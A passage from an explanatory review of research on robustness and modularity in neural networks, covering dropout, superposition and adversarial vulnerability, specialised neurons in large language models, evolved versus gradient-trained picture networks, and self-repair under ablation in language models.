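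*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) reports that silencing one of the groups of neurons that Filan and colleagues found harmed accuracy more than silencing a random group. Neurons in the same group were also easier to activate together. But the groups did not seem to specialise in particular classes of picture, such as sevens or fours. They might still divide the work in some other way, such as by detecting different kinds of stroke.

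Counting features gives another view of what dropout does. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated the number of features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions and describes each pattern of activity as a sum of a few of them. Each direction counts as a possible feature. Bereska and colleagues calculated p, the share of the total activation that each feature accounts for across many inputs, then computed

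H = −Σ p ln p

F = eᴴ

H is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the features divide the activity, and F is the number of effective features. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, H is 0.94 and F is 2.6, because the minor features count for less. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. When this ratio is above 1, the layer represents more effective features than it has neurons, so some features have to overlap.

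Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on small networks whose features they knew, where it correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated directly from the weights. They then trained networks to solve three small puzzles, each of which involved determining whether four digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Higher dropout rates steadily reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%. The decrease was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

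This result is compatible with the idea that dropout gives each neuron more features to represent, because a neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has fewer features than neurons. For example, if eight features are each spread over three of a layer's 12 neurons, the average neuron responds to two features, although the ratio of features to neurons is only 0.67. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout spreads each feature over more neurons, which leaves room for fewer features, so the network drops the less useful ones. However, accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may have had fewer features partly because they had learned less.

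### Attacks through overlapping features

Adversarial training has a different effect from dropout, and the leading explanation involves superposition. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which studies very small networks that have to squeeze many features through few neurons. Each input is a list of feature strengths f, most of which are zero. The network computes

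x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

W is a table of weights that turns the features into a smaller number of activations, x. The second line uses the same table in reverse to reconstruct the features. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is an adjustment the network learns for each feature. Training makes f′ as close to f as possible.

When features are rare enough, the network represents more of them than it has neurons. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, the reconstruction of the first feature (ignoring b) is

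ReLU(f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃)

If only the second feature is present, this gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap does no harm as long as the features appear one at a time.

An attacker can combine the features in ways that ordinary inputs do not. Suppose the first feature is present at full strength and the attacker can change the input by a total distance of 0.1. If each feature had its own neuron, the attacker could lower the reconstruction of the first feature by at most 0.1. With three features in two neurons, the attacker can lower the first feature by 0.082 and raise each of the others by 0.041, which lowers the reconstruction by 0.082 + 0.5 × 0.041 + 0.5 × 0.041, or about 0.12. The effect grows with the square root of the number of features per neuron, so if 100 features share 20 neurons evenly, a change of the same size can shift a feature's reconstruction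 by about 0.22.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms in a toy model. If the overlap between features causes this vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in networks with 100 features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks on data with features of varying rarity to control the amount of superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. They also adversarially trained new networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs, and these networks represented fewer features per neuron. In the networks they compared in detail, the average overlap between features was about half as large with adversarial training as without it.

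Vulnerability did not depend only on the amount of superposition. It dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, even though the network was still in superposition. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than others with the same number of features per neuron. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others.

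Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, looked at the arrangement directly. Their toy networks received evidence for several classes and had to choose the class with the most. From the directions of the features, one can calculate which small change to the input most favours a wrong class. Attacks found by a standard search algorithm closely matched these calculations. When the networks had as many neurons as classes, the features did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. (An attack counted only if it fooled the network without changing the right answer.)

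The arrangement of features may also explain why a picture that fools one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on data in which the classes appeared independently. These networks arranged their features differently from one another, and only 5% of attacks on one worked on another. When certain classes regularly appeared together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks on one worked on another.

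To test more realistic networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers to sort photographs into ten classes, and made each one pass its information through a narrow layer before choosing a class. Overlap between the classes in this layer predicted the side effects of attacks. For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". With two neurons in the layer, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten neurons, one for each class, it was 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded, so overlap in this layer cannot be the only weakness. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

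They also found that a stronger penalty on large weights squeezed the classes into fewer dimensions, even in networks without a narrow layer, and made attacks follow the overlaps more closely. According to the blog post about ants, this is one of the penalties that should produce modules. Penalising weights may reduce the connections between groups, but it can also make features share directions.

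### More features or fewer?

The prediction about adversarial training is harder to test in ordinary networks because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis applied sparse autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been trained against attacks of different strengths. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately while using the same number of features at a time. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might also make a network ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary in simpler ways and are easier to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

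Bereska and colleagues counted effective features and got more mixed results. They trained networks of various sizes on handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, varying the number of classes from two to ten and the strength of the attacks during training from zero upwards.

| Network or task | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
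| Three classes | More with weak attacks, fewer with strong ones |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer of 8 neurons | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | More, even with ten classes |
| Early layers of ResNet-18 | Up to 50% fewer |
| Late layers of ResNet-18 | Up to four times as many |

Bereska and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the demands of the task with the capacity of the network. A large network with an easy task has spare capacity, so it can add features that help it resist attacks, while a small network with a hard task has none and loses some features so that the others interfere less. Consistent with this, the increase in the late layers of ResNet-18 disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide. Some results do not fit, such as networks with fewer features for two classes than for three.

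Capacity may explain why the two studies of ResNet-18 seem to disagree. Gorton and Lewis used versions trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while Bereska and colleagues trained theirs on only ten. If Bereska and colleagues are right, the harder task should leave the network less spare capacity, so adversarial training should reduce the number of features, roughly as Gorton and Lewis reported. The two teams also measured different things, so only a study that applies both measures to the same networks could settle the question.

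Bereska and colleagues see the increases as evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, but that depends on whether the extra features overlap. If a layer of 512 neurons went from 100 effective features to 200, the directions of all 200 could still be at right angles to one another. Since they report the changes relative to each network's starting point, a doubling alone does not show that the network is in superposition. The results refute the simpler prediction that adversarial training always leaves a network with fewer features. They also make it harder to explain why adversarially trained networks often seem easier to interpret, since the reason cannot always be that they have fewer features.

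### Separate directions in shared neurons

Adversarial training can reduce overlap between features without giving them separate neurons. Two features could have a neuron each, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or share both neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles in both cases, so the features don't interfere with each other. But silencing one neuron removes only one feature in the first case and damages both in the second.

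Stevinson and colleagues prove that, in their linear toy model, rotating all the feature directions together does not change the best attack for someone who can alter only the input. Adversarial training therefore encourages such a network to keep its features from overlapping, but not to line them up with neurons. The effect of dropout does depend on whether features line up with neurons, because dropout acts on neurons one at a time.

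Ordinary networks include nonlinear operations such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, so rotating the features can change what the network computes. This might help explain earlier findings, cited by Gorton and Lewis, that neurons in adversarially trained networks more often match concepts people recognise. But Gorton and Lewis did not measure whether adversarial training made the wiring more modular, and neither did Stevinson and colleagues or Bereska and colleagues.

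Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, gave networks neurons with clearer meanings and then tested how robust the networks were, reversing the approach of making networks robust and then examining their neurons. One method prevented neurons in the last layer from having negative activations during training, so that most of them each responded to pictures of a single class. The other added a sparse autoencoder to an already trained network. Zhang and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to sort pictures into 100 classes using the resulting features, and deliberately mislabeled some of the training pictures.

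| Features | Accuracy with correct labels | Accuracy with 90% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 34.4% |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 45.9% |
| From training without negative activations | 66.7% | 48.1% |

Features with clearer meanings barely reduced performance when the labels were correct and improved it greatly when most were wrong. They also helped when Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the pictures and when the team fine-tuned a whole network on only a few examples. This is probably because wrong labels are harder for a classifier to memorise when each feature belongs mostly to one class.

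These results concern whether separating features makes a network robust, and do not show that training for robustness separates them. The disturbances also differ from those in the rest of this section, since a wrong label disturbs what the classifier learns, whereas dropout and adversarial attacks disturb the network's neurons or inputs. Both methods of separating features also leave fewer neurons active at a time, and this sparsity might account for some of the benefit. One could test this by comparing features that are equally sparse but differ in how many meanings each neuron has.

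## How modular are trained neural networks?

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with shuffled ones and found that ordinary training, without dropout or adversarial examples, leaves a network's wiring only slightly more clustered than chance. But wiring is a poor guide to how a network divides its work, and in 2026 several teams measured that division directly. Their results depend on what kind of component they looked for.

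### Modules made of directions

Two signals can share the same neurons but lie along directions at right angles. A search for specialised neurons would miss this separation, but subtracting the activity along one direction removes one signal and leaves the other intact. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for this kind of separation.

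One way to look for modules is to start with two functions, A and B, and search for new coordinates that divide a layer's activations into three blocks: one for A, one for B, and one for everything else. The simplest conversion sorts the neurons into blocks. A rotation can also separate functions whose directions are at right angles. The most flexible option, any reversible linear conversion, works for other angles too. Suppose A runs along (1, 0) and B along (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees away. No rotation gives each its own coordinate, but a reversible linear conversion can, because activations x₁ and x₂ determine both signals. A has strength x₁ − x₂, and B has strength x₂/0.71.

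Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks of 256 neurons that had each learned 11 tasks. They chose the conversion so that a simple readout could do task A from the first block and task B from the second. On new trials, they set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activations back, and let the network continue running. This is the double ablation test applied to blocks of coordinates instead of groups of neurons.

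The score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the result is negative. For example, suppose removing A's block lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing B's block lowers it by 50 on task B and 10 on task A. The score is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The table gives scores for two tasks with nothing in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Saha and colleagues trained some networks with softplus neurons, whose activations are always positive, and others with tanh neurons, whose activations range from −1 to 1.

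| Conversion | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting neurons into blocks | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Any reversible linear conversion | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, the best grouping of neurons that a computer search found scored only 0.08, but the tasks did separate along directions. Both kinds of network had the same amount of random noise in their neurons during training, so noise alone did not give each task its own neurons. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that constant noise does not favor keeping signals in separate neurons.

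The method found no modules when one task included the other, as when the second task was the same comparison with a delay between the stimuli. Even the most flexible conversion then scored no more than about 0.05. As in the evolution experiments, the modules matched divisions in the task.

A flexible conversion might also create a separation that was not there. To check, Saha and colleagues used ten networks that received evidence about motion and colour and had to report on whichever one a cue indicated. Neither sorting nor rotation separated the two functions, but reversible linear conversions scored 0.26 on average. Random conversions with the same flexibility scored 0.001, and conversions fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01, so flexibility alone was not enough to produce the higher score.

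Finding information in a direction also doesn't prove that the network uses it. In these networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion evidence, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

For image and language models, the evidence is weaker. In one image model, a picture's nearest neighbours in the "style" block shared its artistic style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the "content" block. The content block was about five times as good as the style block at finding pictures of the same scene. When neurons were merely sorted into blocks, both ratios were close to 1. Grammar and meaning separated in a similar way in small language models. Saha and colleagues describe these results as dissociations under ablation, but they measured similarity between activations. They did not test whether removing a block made the model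 lose one ability and keep the other, which they name as a next step.

The results support decomposability more than modularity in the sense of separate components. The tanh networks resemble the loudspeaker cone because damaging their neurons harms both tasks, even though the tasks have separate directions. An investigator also has to name the two functions before searching for them, which is harder when the network's abilities are unknown.

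### Specialised neurons in large language models

Broader functions do seem to have some neurons of their own. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (mostly connection weights). They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In humans, each domain relies on a different brain network.

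To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues gave a model pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They then scored every neuron by

(activation on the first problem − activation on the second) × g

where g is how much a small increase in the activation would favour the first answer over the second. A neuron that falls from 2 to 0.5, with g = 0.2, scores 0.3. This estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation without having to test millions of neurons one at a time.

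Han and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. The overlap between two tasks' sets, as a share of all the neurons in either set, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 1,000 neurons would therefore have about 229 in common within a domain and 58 across domains, compared with about one if the sets were random. The domains are therefore distinct but not isolated, and even tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

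They next replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problem, and measured accuracy on the other tasks.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Average fall in accuracy, same domain | Average fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

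Setting the neurons to zero or to their average activation gave similar results. This passes the double ablation test, with groups of neurons as the modules.

This doesn't show that the whole network divides into four parts. The method misses any neuron that has the same activation on both problems, even if the model depends on it, so it could miss neurons that help with every kind of problem. Other neurons may also compensate for the altered ones, which would hide some of the sharing between domains.

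Han and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Saha and colleagues because the two studies examined functions of different breadth. Han and colleagues group grammar and word meaning together as language, whereas Saha and colleagues tried to separate the two. A model could use largely different neurons for language and arithmetic but the same neurons for grammar and meaning. Brains show a similar pattern, with specialised regions that contain neurons responding to mixtures of features.

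*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* identified clusters of modules with distinct patterns of skills, but not the highly localised specialisation found in some biological systems. It compares the models to the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals.

### Why do the partitions form?

A brain could save energy by using only a few neurons for each kind of task. Nothing in the training of these language models penalises active neurons, so Han and colleagues conclude that specialisation does not require pressure to save energy. They suggest that interference causes specialisation instead. Two computations that run at once in the same neurons can corrupt each other. Training can also cause interference, because a weight change that improves arithmetic may damage grammar if both use that weight.

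If this is right, the partitions are related to robustness after all, but robustness to other computations and further training rather than to damage or noisy inputs. However, ruling out energy use as the cause does not show that interference is the cause, and Han and colleagues did not vary the amount of interference.

In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, the neurons separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. The division between kinds of reasoning may therefore appear only when a model can solve the problems, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

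In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter language model twice and applied the same scoring method after every training step. For each of 14 tasks, they tracked the top 1% of neurons (983).

The clearest pattern involved two grammar tasks in which the model had to match a noun to a word such as "this" or "these", one with regular nouns and the other with irregular nouns. Before training, when all the weights were random, the two tasks already shared 15% of their top neurons. A third task, which put an adjective before the noun, shared only about 3% with each of them.

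During training, the overlap between the first two tasks grew mainly in two jumps, which came at similar times in both runs. In one run, the overlap rose by 7 percentage points at step 19 and by 15 points at step 80, after which the tasks shared more than half their top neurons. Most of the neurons involved did not stay in the shared set. In the same run, only 165 of the 2,303 neurons that were in the set at some point during the first 85 steps were in it at both step 24 and step 80.

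Li and Li go too far in concluding that avoiding interference cannot be the origin of the partitions, on the grounds that the partitions exist before learning. A random network turns similar sentences into similar activations, so similar tasks will tend to have the same top neurons even though the network cannot yet do the tasks. Li and Li say that there are no circuits to describe at this stage. Shared neurons that don't help perform a task are not a functional module, and interference could still determine which of them acquire a function later.

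The experiment also provides little evidence about the division between kinds of reasoning. It covered at most 165 steps, about 0.1% of the 143,000 in this model's standard training, and the model was not learning the physical or social tasks. Apart from one brief burst, the physical tasks shared no more neurons with one another than with tasks from other domains.

Some of the overlap in large models may reflect similar wording rather than shared computation. Han and colleagues checked for this and found that similarity in meaning did not fully explain the overlap. Applying the scoring method to untrained copies of the same models would show how much of the pattern comes from training. To test the effect of interference, one could train otherwise identical models on either one domain or several and check whether neurons specialise more when domains compete.

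### Making modules compete

Changing a network's wiring is not enough to separate any functions that ordinary training leaves partly mixed. In Béna and Goodman's two-digit experiment, sparsely connected modules specialised only weakly until they were almost completely separate. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) discusses earlier work that penalised connections between chosen groups of neurons in larger image networks. The weights became clustered, but the groups did not reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks.

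Rossigneux and Haroun made groups of neurons compete for inputs instead of constraining the weights. They divided a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each picture, the module with the strongest activity stays on and the others output zero. Training also rewards the network for having a clear winner on each picture and for using all four modules about equally often. Without the second reward, one module could win every time, leaving the other three unused. The pictures' labels are not used to choose the winner.

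On photographs of 100 kinds of object, the choice of module was much more informative about the object when modules competed. Rossigneux and Haroun measured this with mutual information, which is 0 if the choice is unrelated to the object's class and at most 1.39 with four modules. It was 0.04 in ordinary networks, 0.05 in networks with clustered weights and 0.65 in networks with competing modules. Accuracy was 58.8%, 57.7% and 57.8%, respectively. Related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance.

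The ablation results are less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that responded to it most often, then removed one module at a time.

| Layer and training | Accuracy lost on the module's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer, competing modules | 22.4 points | 11.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Earlier layer, ordinary training | 32.2 points | 21.6 points | 10.6 points |
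| Later layer, competing modules | 27.3 points | 9.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Later layer, ordinary training | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 6.8 points |

In the earlier layer, competition barely increased the difference, even though it made the choice of module about 18 times as informative. A module can thus indicate a class well without being much more necessary for that class than an arbitrary group of neurons. In the later layer, competition clearly made the modules more specialised.

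Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks in which the modules competed but all stayed on. These modules specialised in certain classes too, but each worked poorly when the others were switched off, because they depended on one another. Specialisation therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Independence didn't make the network robust to losing a module either, since each module had become the main one for its own classes.

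### Two networks that draw the same skull

The most direct evidence that a network's behaviour does not determine its organisation comes from very small networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that drew the same picture but had acquired the ability in different ways.

Each network takes a pixel's position, including its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running it on every pixel produces a picture that shows everything the network does. Plotting each neuron's activation across all the pixels shows how the network builds up the final image.

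The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then mutated the networks that generated the chosen pictures, or combined them if there were several, to produce the next 15. Networks started small and occasionally gained neurons and connections. Visitors had no set goal and could continue from pictures that others had published.

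Kumar and colleagues started with a network that produces a picture of a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layers from random weights. The training ran for 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the usual method of gradually adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The second network's picture looked identical to the original skull.

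The networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different neurons corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network contained irregular patterns, and the two sides of the skull matched only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation a unified factored representation. "Unified" means the network works out each thing once and reuses it, and "factored" means independent things stay separate. They call the opposite a fractured entangled representation, in which several mechanisms do what one could and unrelated functions affect one another. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind, perhaps even in large language models.

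Their main test was the weight sweep, in which they gradually changed one weight and redrew the picture at each value. In the evolved network, changing some weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

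A simpler function shows why this happens. A network can compute the symmetric function |x| in one step and multiply it by a weight w, or it can handle the two sides separately:

f(x) = w|x|

f(x) = a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0)

If w, a and b are all 1, the two versions give identical outputs. Changing w to 1.5 makes the first version's curve steeper but keeps it symmetric, whereas changing only a to 1.5 makes the two sides of the second version's curve unequal. The first version is symmetric for any value of w, but the second is symmetric only when a and b are equal.

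The weight sweep therefore tests robustness to weight changes, and the more factored networks did better on it. This supports the optimists' view that robustness and understandable structure go together, but the advantage depends on the type of disturbance. Setting w to zero destroys the whole curve, while setting a to zero leaves the left side intact. Reusing one mechanism protects the symmetry from small changes but makes losing that mechanism more damaging.

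Selection for robustness may have helped produce the evolved networks. Every picture a visitor chose came from a mutated or recombined network, so a network whose offspring mostly produced messy pictures had little chance of leaving descendants. Kumar and colleagues put more weight on the order in which features were discovered. Symmetry appeared between steps 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before anything resembled a skull, and later features built on it, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the final picture. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a similar evolutionary method tried to reproduce existing Picbreeder pictures without people making the selections. It produced larger and more complicated networks than the originals, so evolution alone does not explain the difference.

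### How far does the skull result go?

The trained skull network's patterns looked only slightly more organised when Kumar and colleagues used a standard method to examine its main directions of variation instead of its neurons. When they swept weights along random directions, the trained skull still broke up, while the evolved one changed in meaningful ways.

These checks are not conclusive, because in Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, no rotation separated the two functions but a more flexible conversion did. A similar search could test whether the trained skull network has separable directions for features such as the eyes and the mouth.

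The networks' unusual design is a smaller concern. Their neurons use a mixture of functions, such as sines and bell curves, but networks with only ReLU neurons also became fractured. However, gradient descent failed in all three attempts to reproduce the skull with the evolved network's wiring, so the comparison had to use a denser network.

According to *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026), gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts, but only within a narrow range of network depth and connectivity. If so, gradient descent does not inevitably produce fracture.

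People may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated Picbreeder with AI models choosing the pictures. Changing the weights of one resulting skull network altered the picture fairly smoothly, and most versions still looked like skulls. But the network lacked neat, separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth, so it fell somewhere between the two original networks.

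The difference may also matter when a network learns something new. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses pairs of factored and fractured networks with identical outputs, and reports that the factored ones resist catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during further training. This would be another case in which factored networks are more robust to weight changes.

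It is much less certain that large models are fractured in the same way. Kumar and colleagues cite a case where GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but got ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. This could mean that it used different mechanisms for different objects, but a single mechanism sensitive to wording could make the same mistake. GPT-4 answered correctly, which could mean either that the mechanisms had merged or that each had become accurate. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many examples might unify a representation. Each of their networks was trained on a single picture, so training did little to favor a representation of what skulls have in common.

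The side-by-side comparison covers only three pictures, and Kumar and colleagues judged by eye whether a change was meaningful. They published all the weight sweeps so others could check their selection. A larger comparison would need a numerical measure of fracture and many training runs for each picture.

Even so, the skull networks show that the same behaviour can come from very different internal organisation. Because both networks give the same colours for the same pixels, they are equally robust to changes in the input. For example, if all the coordinates are shifted a few pixels to the left, both draw the same shifted skull. Tests with noisy or altered inputs therefore cannot distinguish the factored network from the fractured one, though changing the weights can.

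## What does robustness mean for taking a neural network apart?

When researchers ablate a component of a language model, the rest of the model often partly compensates, so the component looks less important than it is. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. It happens even in models that never had components removed during training.

### Self-repair in language models

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which can be a word or part of one. Its layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and blocks of neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total, and the model turns the final total into a score for every possible next token. Because the outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to the correct token's score, which is called its direct effect. An ablation measures the total effect,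 which also includes any changes in later components that normally use the missing output.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that an ablation usually did less harm than the direct effect suggested, even though it may also disrupt later components. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. In one example, they did this to the attention heads in layer 18, and the heads in layer 20 then contributed more to the right answer. Other attention layers hardly changed.

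The late blocks of neurons responded too. They lowered the leading answer's score in the intact model, but lowered it less when the layer promoting that answer was missing. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Researchers had already seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. They conjectured that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would favour networks that still work when a component fails.

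Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured

self-repair = change in score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

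Part of the repair needs no other component to take over. Before scoring the words, the model divides the running total by a measure of its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies whatever remains. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, and no other component responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

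Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard this figure as rough.

Some of the rest comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In one test on the model Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final layer often made up for a tenth or more of a head's direct effect, but which neuron did so varied from prompt to prompt.

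Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation. Each layer may correct errors that remain in the running total. If one head fails to make its correction, a later head that can make the same correction does so instead. They acknowledge evidence against this, including that other heads don't seem to compensate for the loss of some heads with basic jobs. If either this explanation or the one based on LayerNorm is right, self-repair is a by-product of how the model calculates and, like the regrowth of Hampton and Adami's networks, a form of robustness that nobody selected for.

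### Backups or counterweights?

The neurons that oppose an attention head are active even while the head is working, although the word "repair" suggests that they switch on only when it fails. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that this constant opposition explains self-repair in general.

They gave four models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and asked whether each was true. In every model, just one or two neurons accounted for between 53% and 57% of the overall effect on the verdict. Instead of removing these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it gradually. They called its strength λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

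E = c + γλ

Here c and γ are constants for that component and type of statement. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose c is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes −2, so it works against the right verdict. When λ falls to 0, it contributes +1. A researcher doing an ablation study might record this as a backup switching on, although the component has followed the same rule in both cases.

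Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, of which 68 responded reliably to the signal: 52 counteracted it and 16 reinforced it. They fitted each component's line at three values of λ and tested it at two others, where the typical error was 9% of the component's range.

Their scale also shows that silencing a neuron may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for true statements and 1 for false ones, so the uninformative value is 2. Setting the activation to zero during a true statement moves it to λ = −2, which signals "false" more strongly than a false statement does.

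The study covers one narrow task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. Self-repair may therefore have different causes in different tasks, although the two studies measured it differently.

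### Removing components together

Ablation can be misleading, as a small circuit in GPT-2 small shows. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that the score for "Mary" normally exceeds the score for "John" by 2.57. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

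Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in tests that examine an intact model's components one at a time. But if Ahmad and colleagues are right, many real backups aren't dormant. Seven of the ten heads they could test in this circuit were counterweights that were already active. They also found that components tended to respond more strongly when their incoming weights were better aligned with the signal, so the weights might help researchers decide where to look.

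When components are tested together, the number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the set. A hundred components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. The three main heads and eight backups in the example form a set of 11, and GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about nine million billion sets of that size. Researchers therefore test only some of the possible sets. In experiments on how models recover from corrupted inputs, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) removes four of a layer's eight heads at a time, but tries only three of the 70 possible choices.

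As a shortcut, Gong and colleagues remove the three main heads and look for other heads that become more important as a result. This takes 284 measurements, two for each of the remaining 141 heads and two shared ones. Their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that looked only at the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, worse than guessing, so the method was finding backups for this particular job, not just heads that respond to any damage.

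The shortcut works only if researchers already know the main components. Adding the heads it found reduced Gong and colleagues' measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so the account of the circuit was still incomplete.

Self-repair can hide a module, so it isn't evidence that no module exists. The three main heads and their backups all help to supply the name, so they could form one functional module with spare parts. To test this, an experimenter would have to remove the whole group and check whether other abilities survive.

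### Genes that matter only in pairs

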